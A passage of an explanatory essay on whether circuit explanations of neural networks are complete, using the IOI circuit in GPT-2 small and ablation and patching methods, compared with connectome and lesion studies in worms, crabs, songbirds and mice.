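# How to tell whether a circuit explanation of a neural network is complete

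## What a circuit explanation is and what it could leave out

Training sets the numbers inside a neural network, but nobody writes down the procedure the network carries out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure from the trained network. One of the field's main products is the circuit explanation, which names the parts of a network that produce some behaviour and describes what each part does.

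A circuit explanation can be correct and still leave something out. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical safety team that reports finding no circuit for deception in a model. The team analyzed 30% of the model's computation, so the circuit could be in the other 70%. The example assumes that someone can measure this percentage, but for a real network it is not obvious what it would be a percentage of. Researchers have also used the word "complete" to mean several different things. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of how a language model computes and a worked explanation to test the distinctions on.

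### What a transformer computes

Most circuit research on language models concerns the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; every layer reads from it and adds a result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, the state after a layer is therefore a plain sum:

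state after the layer = state before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Because everything adds up in this way, researchers can ask what any single part contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors computed at that position and every earlier one. The closer the match, the more weight (the "attention") a position gets. The head then collects a third vector, the value, from each position in proportion to its weight, and adds a transformed version to the residual stream at the query's position. One set of learned weights determines where a head attends and another determines what it carries over, so we can understand one without understanding the other. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately, so it can transform the information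 already there but cannot bring in information from other positions.

An activation is any intermediate value in this process, such as the output of one head on one input. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability for that token.

### One task and one small model

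Much of the literature uses the same example, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still test methods on it because they can compare their results with the published circuit.

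Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the other name. Over 100,000 sentences built from templates, the average difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. But the average probability it gave that name was 49%, since other words could also follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which audits the same model on a different set of prompts, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The definition of "the behaviour" therefore depends on the choice of prompts and score, even before anyone looks inside the model.

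### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A transformer's computation forms a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of this graph said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers choose how large the nodes are. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the nodes in early work were features, meaning properties of the input that the activations encode. Later work extended the term "circuit" to connections between whole components such as attention heads, which Wang and colleagues used as their nodes.

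The basic experiment is ablation, also called a knockout. The experimenter replaces a component's activation so that it no longer carries its usual information, runs the rest of the model, and observes the effect on the output. Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant input. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

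Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Because every IOI sentence repeats one name, an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that some name is repeated, which the task depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They averaged within each template to keep the grammar fixed.

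Resample ablation inserts the activation from another input, and repeats this over many inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) contrasts this method, which averages the effects, with mean ablation, which averages the activations. The two can give different results because an average of several activations may be a value that the model never produces on real text.

Activation patching uses the same operation with a carefully chosen second input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The experimenter first runs the model on a clean prompt, here the John and Mary sentence, and saves the activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, for instance the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, for which the answer is "John". The third repeats the corrupted run but replaces one component's activation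 with the one saved from the clean run. If this shifts the model's output back towards "Mary", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

The procedure also works in reverse, by placing a corrupted activation into a clean run, and the two directions can reveal different parts of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show this with two imaginary circuits. In one, two heads must both work for the output to be right, so breaking either one damages the output, but restoring only one has no effect. In the other, either head is enough, so only restoring reveals them. Testing one head at a time in only one direction can therefore miss parts that the model uses.

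When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads on the IOI task and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three heads that copy the answer to the output. Every head they detected was in the published circuit, so the method's errors were omissions, not false alarms. Patching also misses anything the two prompts have in common. For example, swapping "John" for "Mary" cannot reveal the components that register that the next word should be a name.

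Wang and colleagues used a finer variant, path patching, which changes only what one head passes directly to a chosen recipient and holds the other heads fixed. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then looked for the heads that affect those, and continued backwards through the model.

### The published circuit

The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Wang and colleagues propose that it carries out a rule a person could follow: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Its steps are as follows, in the order the model computes them.

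At the second "John", three *duplicate-token heads* attend back to the first "John". They record that the name has occurred before, and where.

A second route to the same information takes two steps. First, two *previous-token heads* record at the word "and" that "John" came just before it. Then four *induction heads*, active at the second "John", can find "and" by searching for a position with this record.

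Induction heads are a known structure that appears in many other tasks. Elhage and colleagues first described them in small models without MLP blocks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by two properties, tested on repeated sequences of random tokens: the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it raises that token's logit. If a text contains "D urs ley" and later "D" again, an induction head raises the logit of "urs". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the mechanism needs two layers because the second "D" and the earlier "urs" share no information until an earlier layer has copied information between positions.

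According to Wang and colleagues, the output of these heads in the IOI circuit points to where "John" first appeared and gives a second sign that the name is a duplicate. This role is unusual for them, but continuing the pattern would mean predicting "and", which wouldn't help.

Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for the subject, "John") act at the last word, "to". They attend mainly to the second "John", copy the information that earlier heads wrote there, and add it to the queries of later heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output, one for the name itself and one for its position. They patched in activations from sentences where one or both signals were wrong. Let *P* be 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when it is inverted, and let *T* be the same for the name signal, with 0 for a random name. The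 logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") was roughly 2.31 × *P* + 0.99 × *T*, with a mean error of 7% of the normal value. The position signal therefore had more than twice the effect of the name signal. With both signals inverted, the logit for "John" was higher than the logit for "Mary" by about as much as it is normally lower.

Three heads called *name movers* perform the last step. They are also active at "to", where they attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name they attend to into the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

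Two more groups of heads fit the three-step rule less well. The two *negative name movers* lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong. The remaining eight heads are *backup name movers*, which take over the copying when an experimenter knocks out the regular name movers.

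### Four things an explanation can omit

Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for a circuit. It is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing the task doesn't need. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which gives the answer, a circuit with only one of them matches the model's performance perfectly but leaves out the other. For this reason, Wang and colleagues reported a separate incompleteness score alongside the share of the model's logit difference that their circuit reproduced, which they put at 87%. Later work has disputed that figure.

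Barez and colleagues define completeness by how much of the model's behaviour the identified components explain. They suggest measuring it by the share of prompts on which those components have a real effect, or by the share of variance left unexplained. The two measures capture different properties, and neither covers whether anyone understands what the components do. It helps to distinguish four kinds of omission.

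A circuit explanation can leave out components that the behaviour depends on. The IOI circuit lists only attention heads, but Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running in all their main experiments, even when they ran the circuit "alone". Knocking out any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. The circuit's 26 heads therefore depend on parts that the explanation does not describe. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words by meaning and works in parallel with the kind that copies token by token. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. An account of copying that listed only the token-level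 heads would have left out the heads that copy by meaning.

A circuit explanation can leave out part of the behaviour's variation. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit's average logit difference with the model's. Suppose a model scores 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, and a circuit scores 3.5 on both. The averages match, yet the circuit accounts for none of the difference between the sentences. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. The choice of score also hides some variation, because the logit difference between two names stays the same when both logits rise or fall equally, as they might when the model more or less strongly expects a name.

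A circuit explanation can leave out what the model does on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. All the sentences behind this circuit were generated from fifteen templates, each in two orders, and a list of 100 first names. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. This result partly supports the explanation, because Wang and colleagues got the idea for the test from the circuit's reliance on detecting duplicates. But on the altered sentences the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that never arises in the original set and that the published explanation does not cover. Heimersheim and Nanda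 make the general point that patching results hold for the prompts used and don't show how the model behaves on others.

**What a listed component computes.** An explanation can correctly list a head but describe what it computes vaguely or wrongly. Wang and colleagues wrote that they did not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and that they had not investigated how induction heads come to produce a position signal. In 2022 they called head 7 in layer 10 a negative name mover. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) still runs its tests on the published circuit but calls this head a copy-suppression head, following later work by McDougall and colleagues. The new description changed what the head is supposed to do but not which heads are on the list.

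A circuit can pass on any one of these and fail on another. Declaring the whole network to be the circuit leaves out no component and reproduces all of the behaviour's variation on every input, but it explains nothing. Conversely, an explanation could account for a few heads down to their weights and still miss a parallel route. The IOI circuit falls in between. It scores well on average over its own templates, but its explanation treats the MLP blocks as given and only partly covers several of its heads.

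## Animal circuits that were mapped and then explained again

Neuroscientists were explaining behaviour with circuits long before anyone tried it on a transformer, and they have had wiring diagrams of a few small animals for decades. We can therefore compare what they inferred from the diagrams with what later experiments showed.

The diagrams record synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a substance that makes the next neuron more active (excitation) or less active (inhibition). At an electrical synapse, also called a gap junction, current flows directly between the two cells. A connectome is a map of all the synapses in a nervous system.

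### Touch avoidance in the worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons in its hermaphrodite form. White, Southgate and colleagues (1986), in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, reconstructed its wiring from electron microscope images of successive thin slices of the worm. Each type of neuron has a short name, such as PLM or AVD.

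A worm backs away from a light touch on the head and moves forwards faster after a touch on the tail. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) explained both responses using the worm's wiring diagram, which they had before its full publication because some of them had also worked on the mapping. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Martin Chalfie combined the diagram with earlier findings to predict which interneurons (neurons that link sensory neurons to motor neurons) would carry each response. The team then killed the precursors of chosen neurons with a laser and watched how the animals behaved without those neurons. They found that signals from a touch on the tail travel from the PLM sensory neurons through one type of interneuron, PVC. Signals from a touch on the head travel through AVD and,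 once the worm has matured, also through AVB.

Later experiments support this account. *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* (2025) cites cell ablation, stimulation with light and activity recordings as evidence that worms need PVC to respond to a touch on the tail. It also reports that the response depends on the activity of the gene *cfi-1* in PVC, which a wiring diagram does not show.

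But nobody could have picked out the important connections from the wiring diagram alone. The PLM neurons make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron, but only PVC is essential for the response, and PLM connects to it through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For head touch, only two of 58 synapses, both gap junctions, form the key link to AVD. Researchers found the same mismatch between the number of synapses and their importance in other worm circuits. Cornelia Bargmann, who studies the worm, and Eve Marder, who studies a crab circuit described below, concluded that early guesses about how information flows through the diagram were largely wrong.

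The touch neurons also have many synapses outside the touch circuit, and Chalfie and colleagues suspected that these modify other behaviours. An experimenter who scores only whether the worm moves away would not detect such effects. The circuit could therefore be complete for touch avoidance and still omit most of what its sensory neurons do.

By 2013, researchers had found a function for over 60% of the worm's neuron types, but they did not know what most of the connections did. In a public debate reported by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon said that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Bargmann replied that her laboratory starts from the wiring diagrams every time it plans an experiment. The two positions are compatible, because Chalfie succeeded by using the diagram to decide which cells to kill, and the evidence came from killing them.

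### One neuron with opposite effects

The diagram is hard to read partly because the same wires can support more than one behaviour. The worm's ADL sensory neurons respond to a pheromone, a chemical that worms use to signal to each other. ADL's chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its gap junctions to a neuron called RMG promote the opposite behaviour, gathering with other worms.

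The balance depends on the animal's state. RMG collects signals from several sensory neurons through gap junctions. A receptor called NPR-1 can inhibit RMG, which effectively silences the gap-junction route but leaves the sensory neurons' chemical synapses working.

Someone who studied ADL only in worms with an inhibited RMG would conclude, correctly for those worms, that ADL is an avoidance neuron. Their explanation would include the correct neuron and synapses but fail for worms in another state. More anatomical detail would not help, because the wiring diagram contains both routes regardless of the worm's state.

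Another worm neuron, RIM, shows that an inactive component can still have an effect. When RIM is active, it releases chemical transmitters that make the worm's backward movements last longer. When RIM's voltage drops, its gap junctions help suppress the circuit for backward movement, so the worm's forward runs last longer. Killing RIM removes both influences, so it is not equivalent to RIM being quiet. Zero ablation in a transformer has a similar problem, because zero is not necessarily a neutral value for the components that receive it.

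### The crab's stomach rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis* is a cluster of about 27 neurons that controls the stomach. Researchers worked out its wiring mainly by recording from the neurons, so they had activity data from the start, which the makers of the worm diagram mostly lacked.

The ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm runs continuously in three phases and squeezes the passage that leads out of the stomach. The gastric mill rhythm starts and stops, and it moves the teeth that grind food. Researchers studied the rhythms separately and drew them as two circuits, each with its own neurons. But the neurons of the two circuits have many connections with each other, and many can switch from one rhythm to the other. The division was a convenience for researchers, and an account of the pyloric circuit that stops there leaves out neurons that sometimes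 join the circuit and the conditions under which they do.

Those conditions depend largely on neuromodulators, such as serotonin, dopamine and neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules). Neuromodulators can spread well beyond a single synapse and change how neurons behave for seconds, minutes or hours. They can affect every neuron and synapse in the crab's ganglion. A synapse that is visible under the microscope may have no effect until a particular modulator strengthens it. Modulators can also start or stop a whole rhythm or change the order in which neurons fire. The wiring diagram describes a set of possible circuits, and the modulators present determine which one is operating.

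Even without modulators, wiring does not determine activity. In one experiment, researchers took two neurons from the ganglion that do not normally connect and used a computer to imitate inhibitory synapses between them. The neurons began to fire in alternation. The researchers could greatly change the speed of the alternation by adjusting the strength of the artificial synapses, or by leaving the connections unchanged and adjusting one electrical current in the membrane of a single neuron.

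### The same rhythm from different mechanisms

Biologists call it degeneracy when different mechanisms produce the same output. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed it by simulating the pyloric circuit with many different settings. The standard model reduces this circuit to three cells, which fire in a fixed order and inhibit each other through seven synapses. Its settings are conductances, which determine how much current flows through each type of channel or synapse. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) uses a version with 27 conductances inside the cells and seven between them.

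The modeller searches systematically, choosing a range of values for each setting, simulating every combination, and keeping the models whose rhythm meets criteria taken from recordings of real animals. Prinz, Bucher and Marder found that very different combinations met these criteria. The models all had the same wiring diagram and produced much the same rhythm, but with different strengths and different balances of currents.

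*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) first collected simulated circuits that met a general definition of a pyloric rhythm. The definition was loose enough to cover several behaviours, because the cells in some circuits started and stopped firing in different orders. The study then built a second collection under a stricter requirement, and all of its circuits had the same firing order. Even in this second collection, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the range that the simulation allowed. The sample was too small to show how the parameters compensated for each other.

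The 2025 paper's title also states that the rhythm tolerates changes to the synapses better than changes to the currents inside the cells. If this holds in the animal, a wiring diagram omits the settings to which the rhythm is most sensitive.

Real circuits vary too. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (2020) describes conductances that differ several-fold between animals with nearly identical activity. Extreme temperatures reveal these differences, because the pyloric rhythm then breaks down in different ways in different animals. Experimenters could not have distinguished these circuits by recording at normal temperatures, however many recordings they made.

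A single network can also produce the same change through different mechanisms. In one simulation of five neurons, two fired in a fast rhythm, two fired in a slow rhythm, and the fifth could join either pair. The modellers could switch the fifth neuron between rhythms by changing the electrical synapses, the chemical synapses onto that neuron, or the chemical synapses within each pair. An explanation that named one of these changes as the cause could be correct for the case its author studied and still miss the other two.

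### Predicting the worm's activity from its wiring

Until recently, researchers could compare wiring with signalling only in small parts of the worm. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, extended the comparison to most of its head. They used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded how the others responded. Over 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They counted a pair as functionally connected if activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, directly or indirectly. Under a strict statistical test, 6% of the pairs were functionally connected. Many others showed some response, but not consistently enough to classify them as connected or unconnected.

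Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons further apart in the diagram. But for a large fraction of directly wired pairs, the test indicated that no signal passed. Randi and colleagues then used the diagram to simulate the whole network, with signals free to take every available path. They estimated the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from the genes active in the cells. The R² between simulated and measured responses was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections, improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

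Some of the missing signals travel outside the synapses. Worm neurons release neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in mutant worms in which this release is impaired, and the wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better. They also examined RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, activating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only through signals outside the synapses.

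The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes a separate 2023 map of "wireless" signalling, in which neurons have on average more neuropeptide connections than synaptic ones. The connectome is not a full list of connections, because it omits these: an electron microscope cannot show where a drifting molecule will act.

The atlas was recorded from immobilized worms, and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible also made them sluggish. When free to move, they averaged 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The same stimulation often produced different responses from one trial to the next, sometimes with the opposite sign. Randi and colleagues also noted that their simulation may have failed partly because of wrong assumptions.

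A second model from the same laboratory, described in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024), did much better. It learns the strength of each connection from the atlas recordings, and the connectome limits it to connections where the worm has a synapse. On worms left out of the fitting, the model's predictions matched the measured responses 92% as well as the measured responses matched across animals. Models with a scrambled connectome did much worse, and adding connections beyond the real ones did not improve the predictions. Andrew Leifer, who led both projects, told The Transmitter that most signalling happens along the wires.

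These results conflict less than they seem to. The failed simulation was meant to derive activity from anatomy, and even its fitted version relied on simplifying assumptions. In the successful model, anatomy determined only which connections could exist, and everything else came from recordings of activity. The scrambled versions show that the real wiring contributes information, but not that it is enough, since the model also needed the recordings.

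The model may also predict a response accurately but have the wrong mechanism for it. It has no neuropeptides, so it can explain responses such as those to RID only through chains of synapses. But the mutant experiments indicate that the real responses to RID depend largely on neuropeptide release. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the project, told The Transmitter that only the model "knows" where the causal link comes from, and suggested testing it on sensory pathways that biologists already understand fairly well. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, said that wireless signalling may matter a lot for individual connections even if it carries a minority of signals overall. An average over the whole network can hide those connections.

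Work on this problem continues in worms and flies. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) combines wiring and recordings to model a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) applied a related approach to the fruit fly in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) point out that the fly's wiring shows which neurons can affect each other but not how strongly, and propose a way to estimate the strengths by experiment. The review *Connectomes* (2026) describes a simulation built from wiring as a twin of the wiring in a single state, rather than of the living brain. For the worm, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still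 calls the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved, forty years after the wiring diagram was published.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

A model based on a connectome can behave like the animal without working like it. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* with a deliberately absurd model. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fruit fly body and got the fly to walk.

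The fly body has 148 sensors that report the angles and movements of its legs and body. Brunton and colleagues fed these signals at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They based the strengths of the worm's connections on synapse counts and kept them fixed. They added an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. They trained only this added network, using reinforcement learning and rewarding it for imitating recordings of real flies.

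The simulated fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between its legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues concluded that the model reveals nothing about either animal, because all the learning took place in the added network. In their view, a random network could have replaced the worm's connectome.

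*The digital sphinx* does not include that comparison, and the journal's reviewers asked for it. One suggested replacing the connectome with a random or shuffled network. Another doubted that the model was meaningless, since worms also move rhythmically and the trained network might have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuit. The same reviewer asked how anyone could have known from the results alone that the model was bad if it had contained a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections, a question the experiment does not answer.

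These objections don't change the main lesson, which is that a realistic walk was not evidence that the worm's neurons were doing what a fly's neurons do, because a flexible component outside the connectome could compensate for the mismatch. A shuffled control would at least have shown whether the specific wiring mattered, as it did for the model fitted to the atlas. The same caution applies when researchers test a transformer circuit while other parts of the model keep running, as Wang and colleagues did with the MLP blocks.

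### What carries over to artificial networks

Many of the gaps in the animal explanations came from missing measurements. Biologists could not see neuropeptide signals in a connectome, could not read the strength or sign of a connection from its anatomy, and had to combine data from animals that differed from each other. None of these problems applies to a transformer whose weights are available. Every connection and its strength are known, and no signal travels outside the computation graph. Researchers can record every activation and rerun the same input on identical copies of the model with a single change. Neuroscientists have long wanted a way to silence one connection between two neurons without disturbing anything else those neurons do, and path patching does almost exactly this for attention heads.

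Developers can record everything about a given run of an artificial network, so missing data is a much weaker excuse for an incomplete circuit explanation than it is in biology. But complete data is not an explanation, because developers may still not know which of the recorded quantities the behaviour depends on. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, yet these can form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so nobody can test every combination to see which ones matter.

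Degeneracy between animals, as in the pyloric simulations, suggests that two artificial networks with the same behaviour may have different mechanisms, so a circuit found in one need not exist in the other. This limits how far an explanation generalizes, but it does not make the explanation of the original network incomplete. Redundancy within one network, such as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, can make an explanation incomplete. Researchers can test many combinations of knockouts on exact copies of the same network, whereas biologists would need to find another animal, but they still have to choose which combinations to try.

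Transformer circuits also depend on context, as animal circuits do. ADL can drive opposite behaviours, and crab neurons can change rhythms, without any change in the wiring diagram. A transformer's weights likewise stay fixed while its attention heads play different roles in different text, as the induction heads do in the IOI circuit. Everything that changes a transformer's activity is in the input or the computation itself, so it has no hidden neuromodulators. But there are far too many possible inputs to run them all, and even a complete recording of one prompt does not show what the same heads will do on the next.

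## Knockout experiments and the parts they miss

A knockout shows what a system does without one of its parts. Researchers usually want to know what the part contributes while the system is intact, which can be different because the rest of the system reacts to the loss. Other parts may take over, making an important part look dispensable. The sudden loss may also disrupt parts that would otherwise work normally, making the missing part look more important than it was. Neuroscientists encountered both problems before interpretability researchers did.

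### Silencing parts of a brain

A male zebra finch sings a few syllables in a fixed order. Otchy and colleagues (2015) interfered with NIf, a brain region involved in singing. Briefly silencing it disrupted the song immediately, but destroying it caused only temporary problems, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird*, which cites this experiment among others on NIf, reports that the disruptions in adult birds last for hours to days.

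Silencing this region briefly harms an adult bird's singing more than losing the region permanently does. If the birds needed it to sing, permanent loss should do at least as much harm. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to circuits downstream of the region, which sudden silencing disrupts. Given time, the birds can sing without the region. An experimenter who had tried only brief silencing would have concluded that it was essential.

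However, recovery does not prove that the lost part did nothing. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted the inhibitory neurons in HVC, another song region of the zebra finch. The song began to degrade after two to five days and by the tenth day bore no resemblance to the original. It later recovered, although the neurons' activity only partly did. The birds apparently regained the old behavior with a circuit that worked somewhat differently.

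A transformer's weights stay fixed during an experiment, so it cannot adjust over days, and any compensation has to happen within a single run. Hu and colleagues also describe a mouse experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) that is closer to this case, because the compensation took place within one trial.

The mice performed a delayed-response task. *A midbrain-thalamus-cortex circuit reorganizes cortical dynamics to initiate movement* describes one version, in which an object touches a mouse's whiskers at one of two positions to signal whether to lick left or right. The mouse must then wait 1.2 seconds for a sound before it licks. During the wait, neurons in both the left and right halves of a planning area called the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) fire in a pattern that predicts which way the mouse will lick.

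When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Silencing only one half could not have shown where the restored activity came from, but comparing the two results indicated that each half can hold the plan by itself and pass it back to the other.

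The control of eye movements shows similar redundancy. Two areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques, reports that animals have only temporary difficulties after permanently losing either area, but lasting difficulties after losing both. A researcher who removed one area at a time and waited for the animal to recover could have concluded that neither area contributes to eye movements.

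Silencing two parts together isn't always enough either, because another backup may remain. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* describes experiments that disturbed the activity in ALM indirectly, by stimulating cells in the cerebellum. The planning activity came back afterwards, even when the experimenters stimulated both sides. The paper suggests that other cortical areas, or the basal ganglia, may keep enough information to restart it.

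### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues met the same problem in GPT-2 small. They knocked out the three name movers, heads that copy the right name into the output, all at once to check that they had not overlooked any similar heads. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads now had a strong direct effect on the logits. They labelled eight of these backup name movers, keeping every head that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. On the intact model, four of the eight already attended to names much as the regular name movers do. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two mainly followed the subject, "John". Some of the compensation also came from heads they had already listed. The two negative name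 movers worked less strongly against the right answer, and one of them began to support it.

Removing the name movers as a group does so little damage that they look almost irrelevant. Wang and colleagues had been able to find them because path patching holds the other heads fixed, which prevented the backup heads from compensating and hiding the effect.

### A test that removes parts from both

The backup heads led Wang and colleagues to a stricter test than asking whether a circuit works by itself. Let *F*(*M*) be the average logit difference of the full model and *F*(*C*) that of the circuit *C* running alone, with all heads outside it knocked out. Now choose a set *K* of components from the circuit and knock them out of both. The notation *C*\\*K* means the circuit without *K*. The circuit is complete if, for every subset *K* of *C*,

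|*F*(*C*\\*K*) − *F*(*M*\\*K*)| is small.

The incompleteness score is the difference between the circuit's performance and the full model's after the same components are knocked out of both. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the knockout should affect both equally. When the full model performs better, something outside the circuit must be contributing.

Suppose a model has two parallel routes to the answer, joined by OR. The logit difference is 4 with either route or both, and 0 with neither. A researcher finds only route 1 and calls it the circuit. The circuit alone scores 4, the same as the model, so it is perfectly faithful. But if the researcher knocks out route 1 in both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 4 through route 2. The incompleteness score is the gap between them, 4, which is the largest possible here. If the circuit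 contained both routes, the two scores would match whichever routes the researcher knocked out.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could not test them all. They chose *K* in three ways. They drew ten sets at random. They also knocked out whole groups, such as all the name movers, because a backup head missing from the circuit should become detectable when all the heads it backs up are gone. Finally, they ran a greedy search that builds a set one head at a time. At each step, it considers ten randomly chosen heads from those that remain and adds the one that appears to give the strongest evidence that the circuit is incomplete.

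Incompleteness scores were all small for random sets and whole groups, but the greedy search found sets with scores up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit's faithfulness figure is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. Wang and colleagues therefore say that their circuit fails the most challenging tests.

The greedy search gives only a lower bound on the worst score, since it checks a tiny fraction of the subsets. Its description is also slightly ambiguous. In the main text, the search maximizes the incompleteness score, but the printed algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, without using the full model. A set with a score of 3.09 is a counterexample to completeness however the search found it.

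The test showed that the circuit was incomplete, but these sets did not identify any missing component. One set combines a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous-token heads. Another combines two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues found no clear interpretation for such mixtures and left them for future work.

Wang and colleagues also ran the test on a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. This circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full published circuit fell short by 0.46. On faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit looked better. But knocking out random sets of heads and whole groups showed that it was incomplete, because the knockouts hurt the circuit much more than the model. The two circuits did about equally badly on the greedy search, so adding the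 backup heads had fixed the failures the researchers knew how to look for, but not the ones an automated search could find.

### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* tested whether compensation also occurs in a model trained without dropout. It used a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays.

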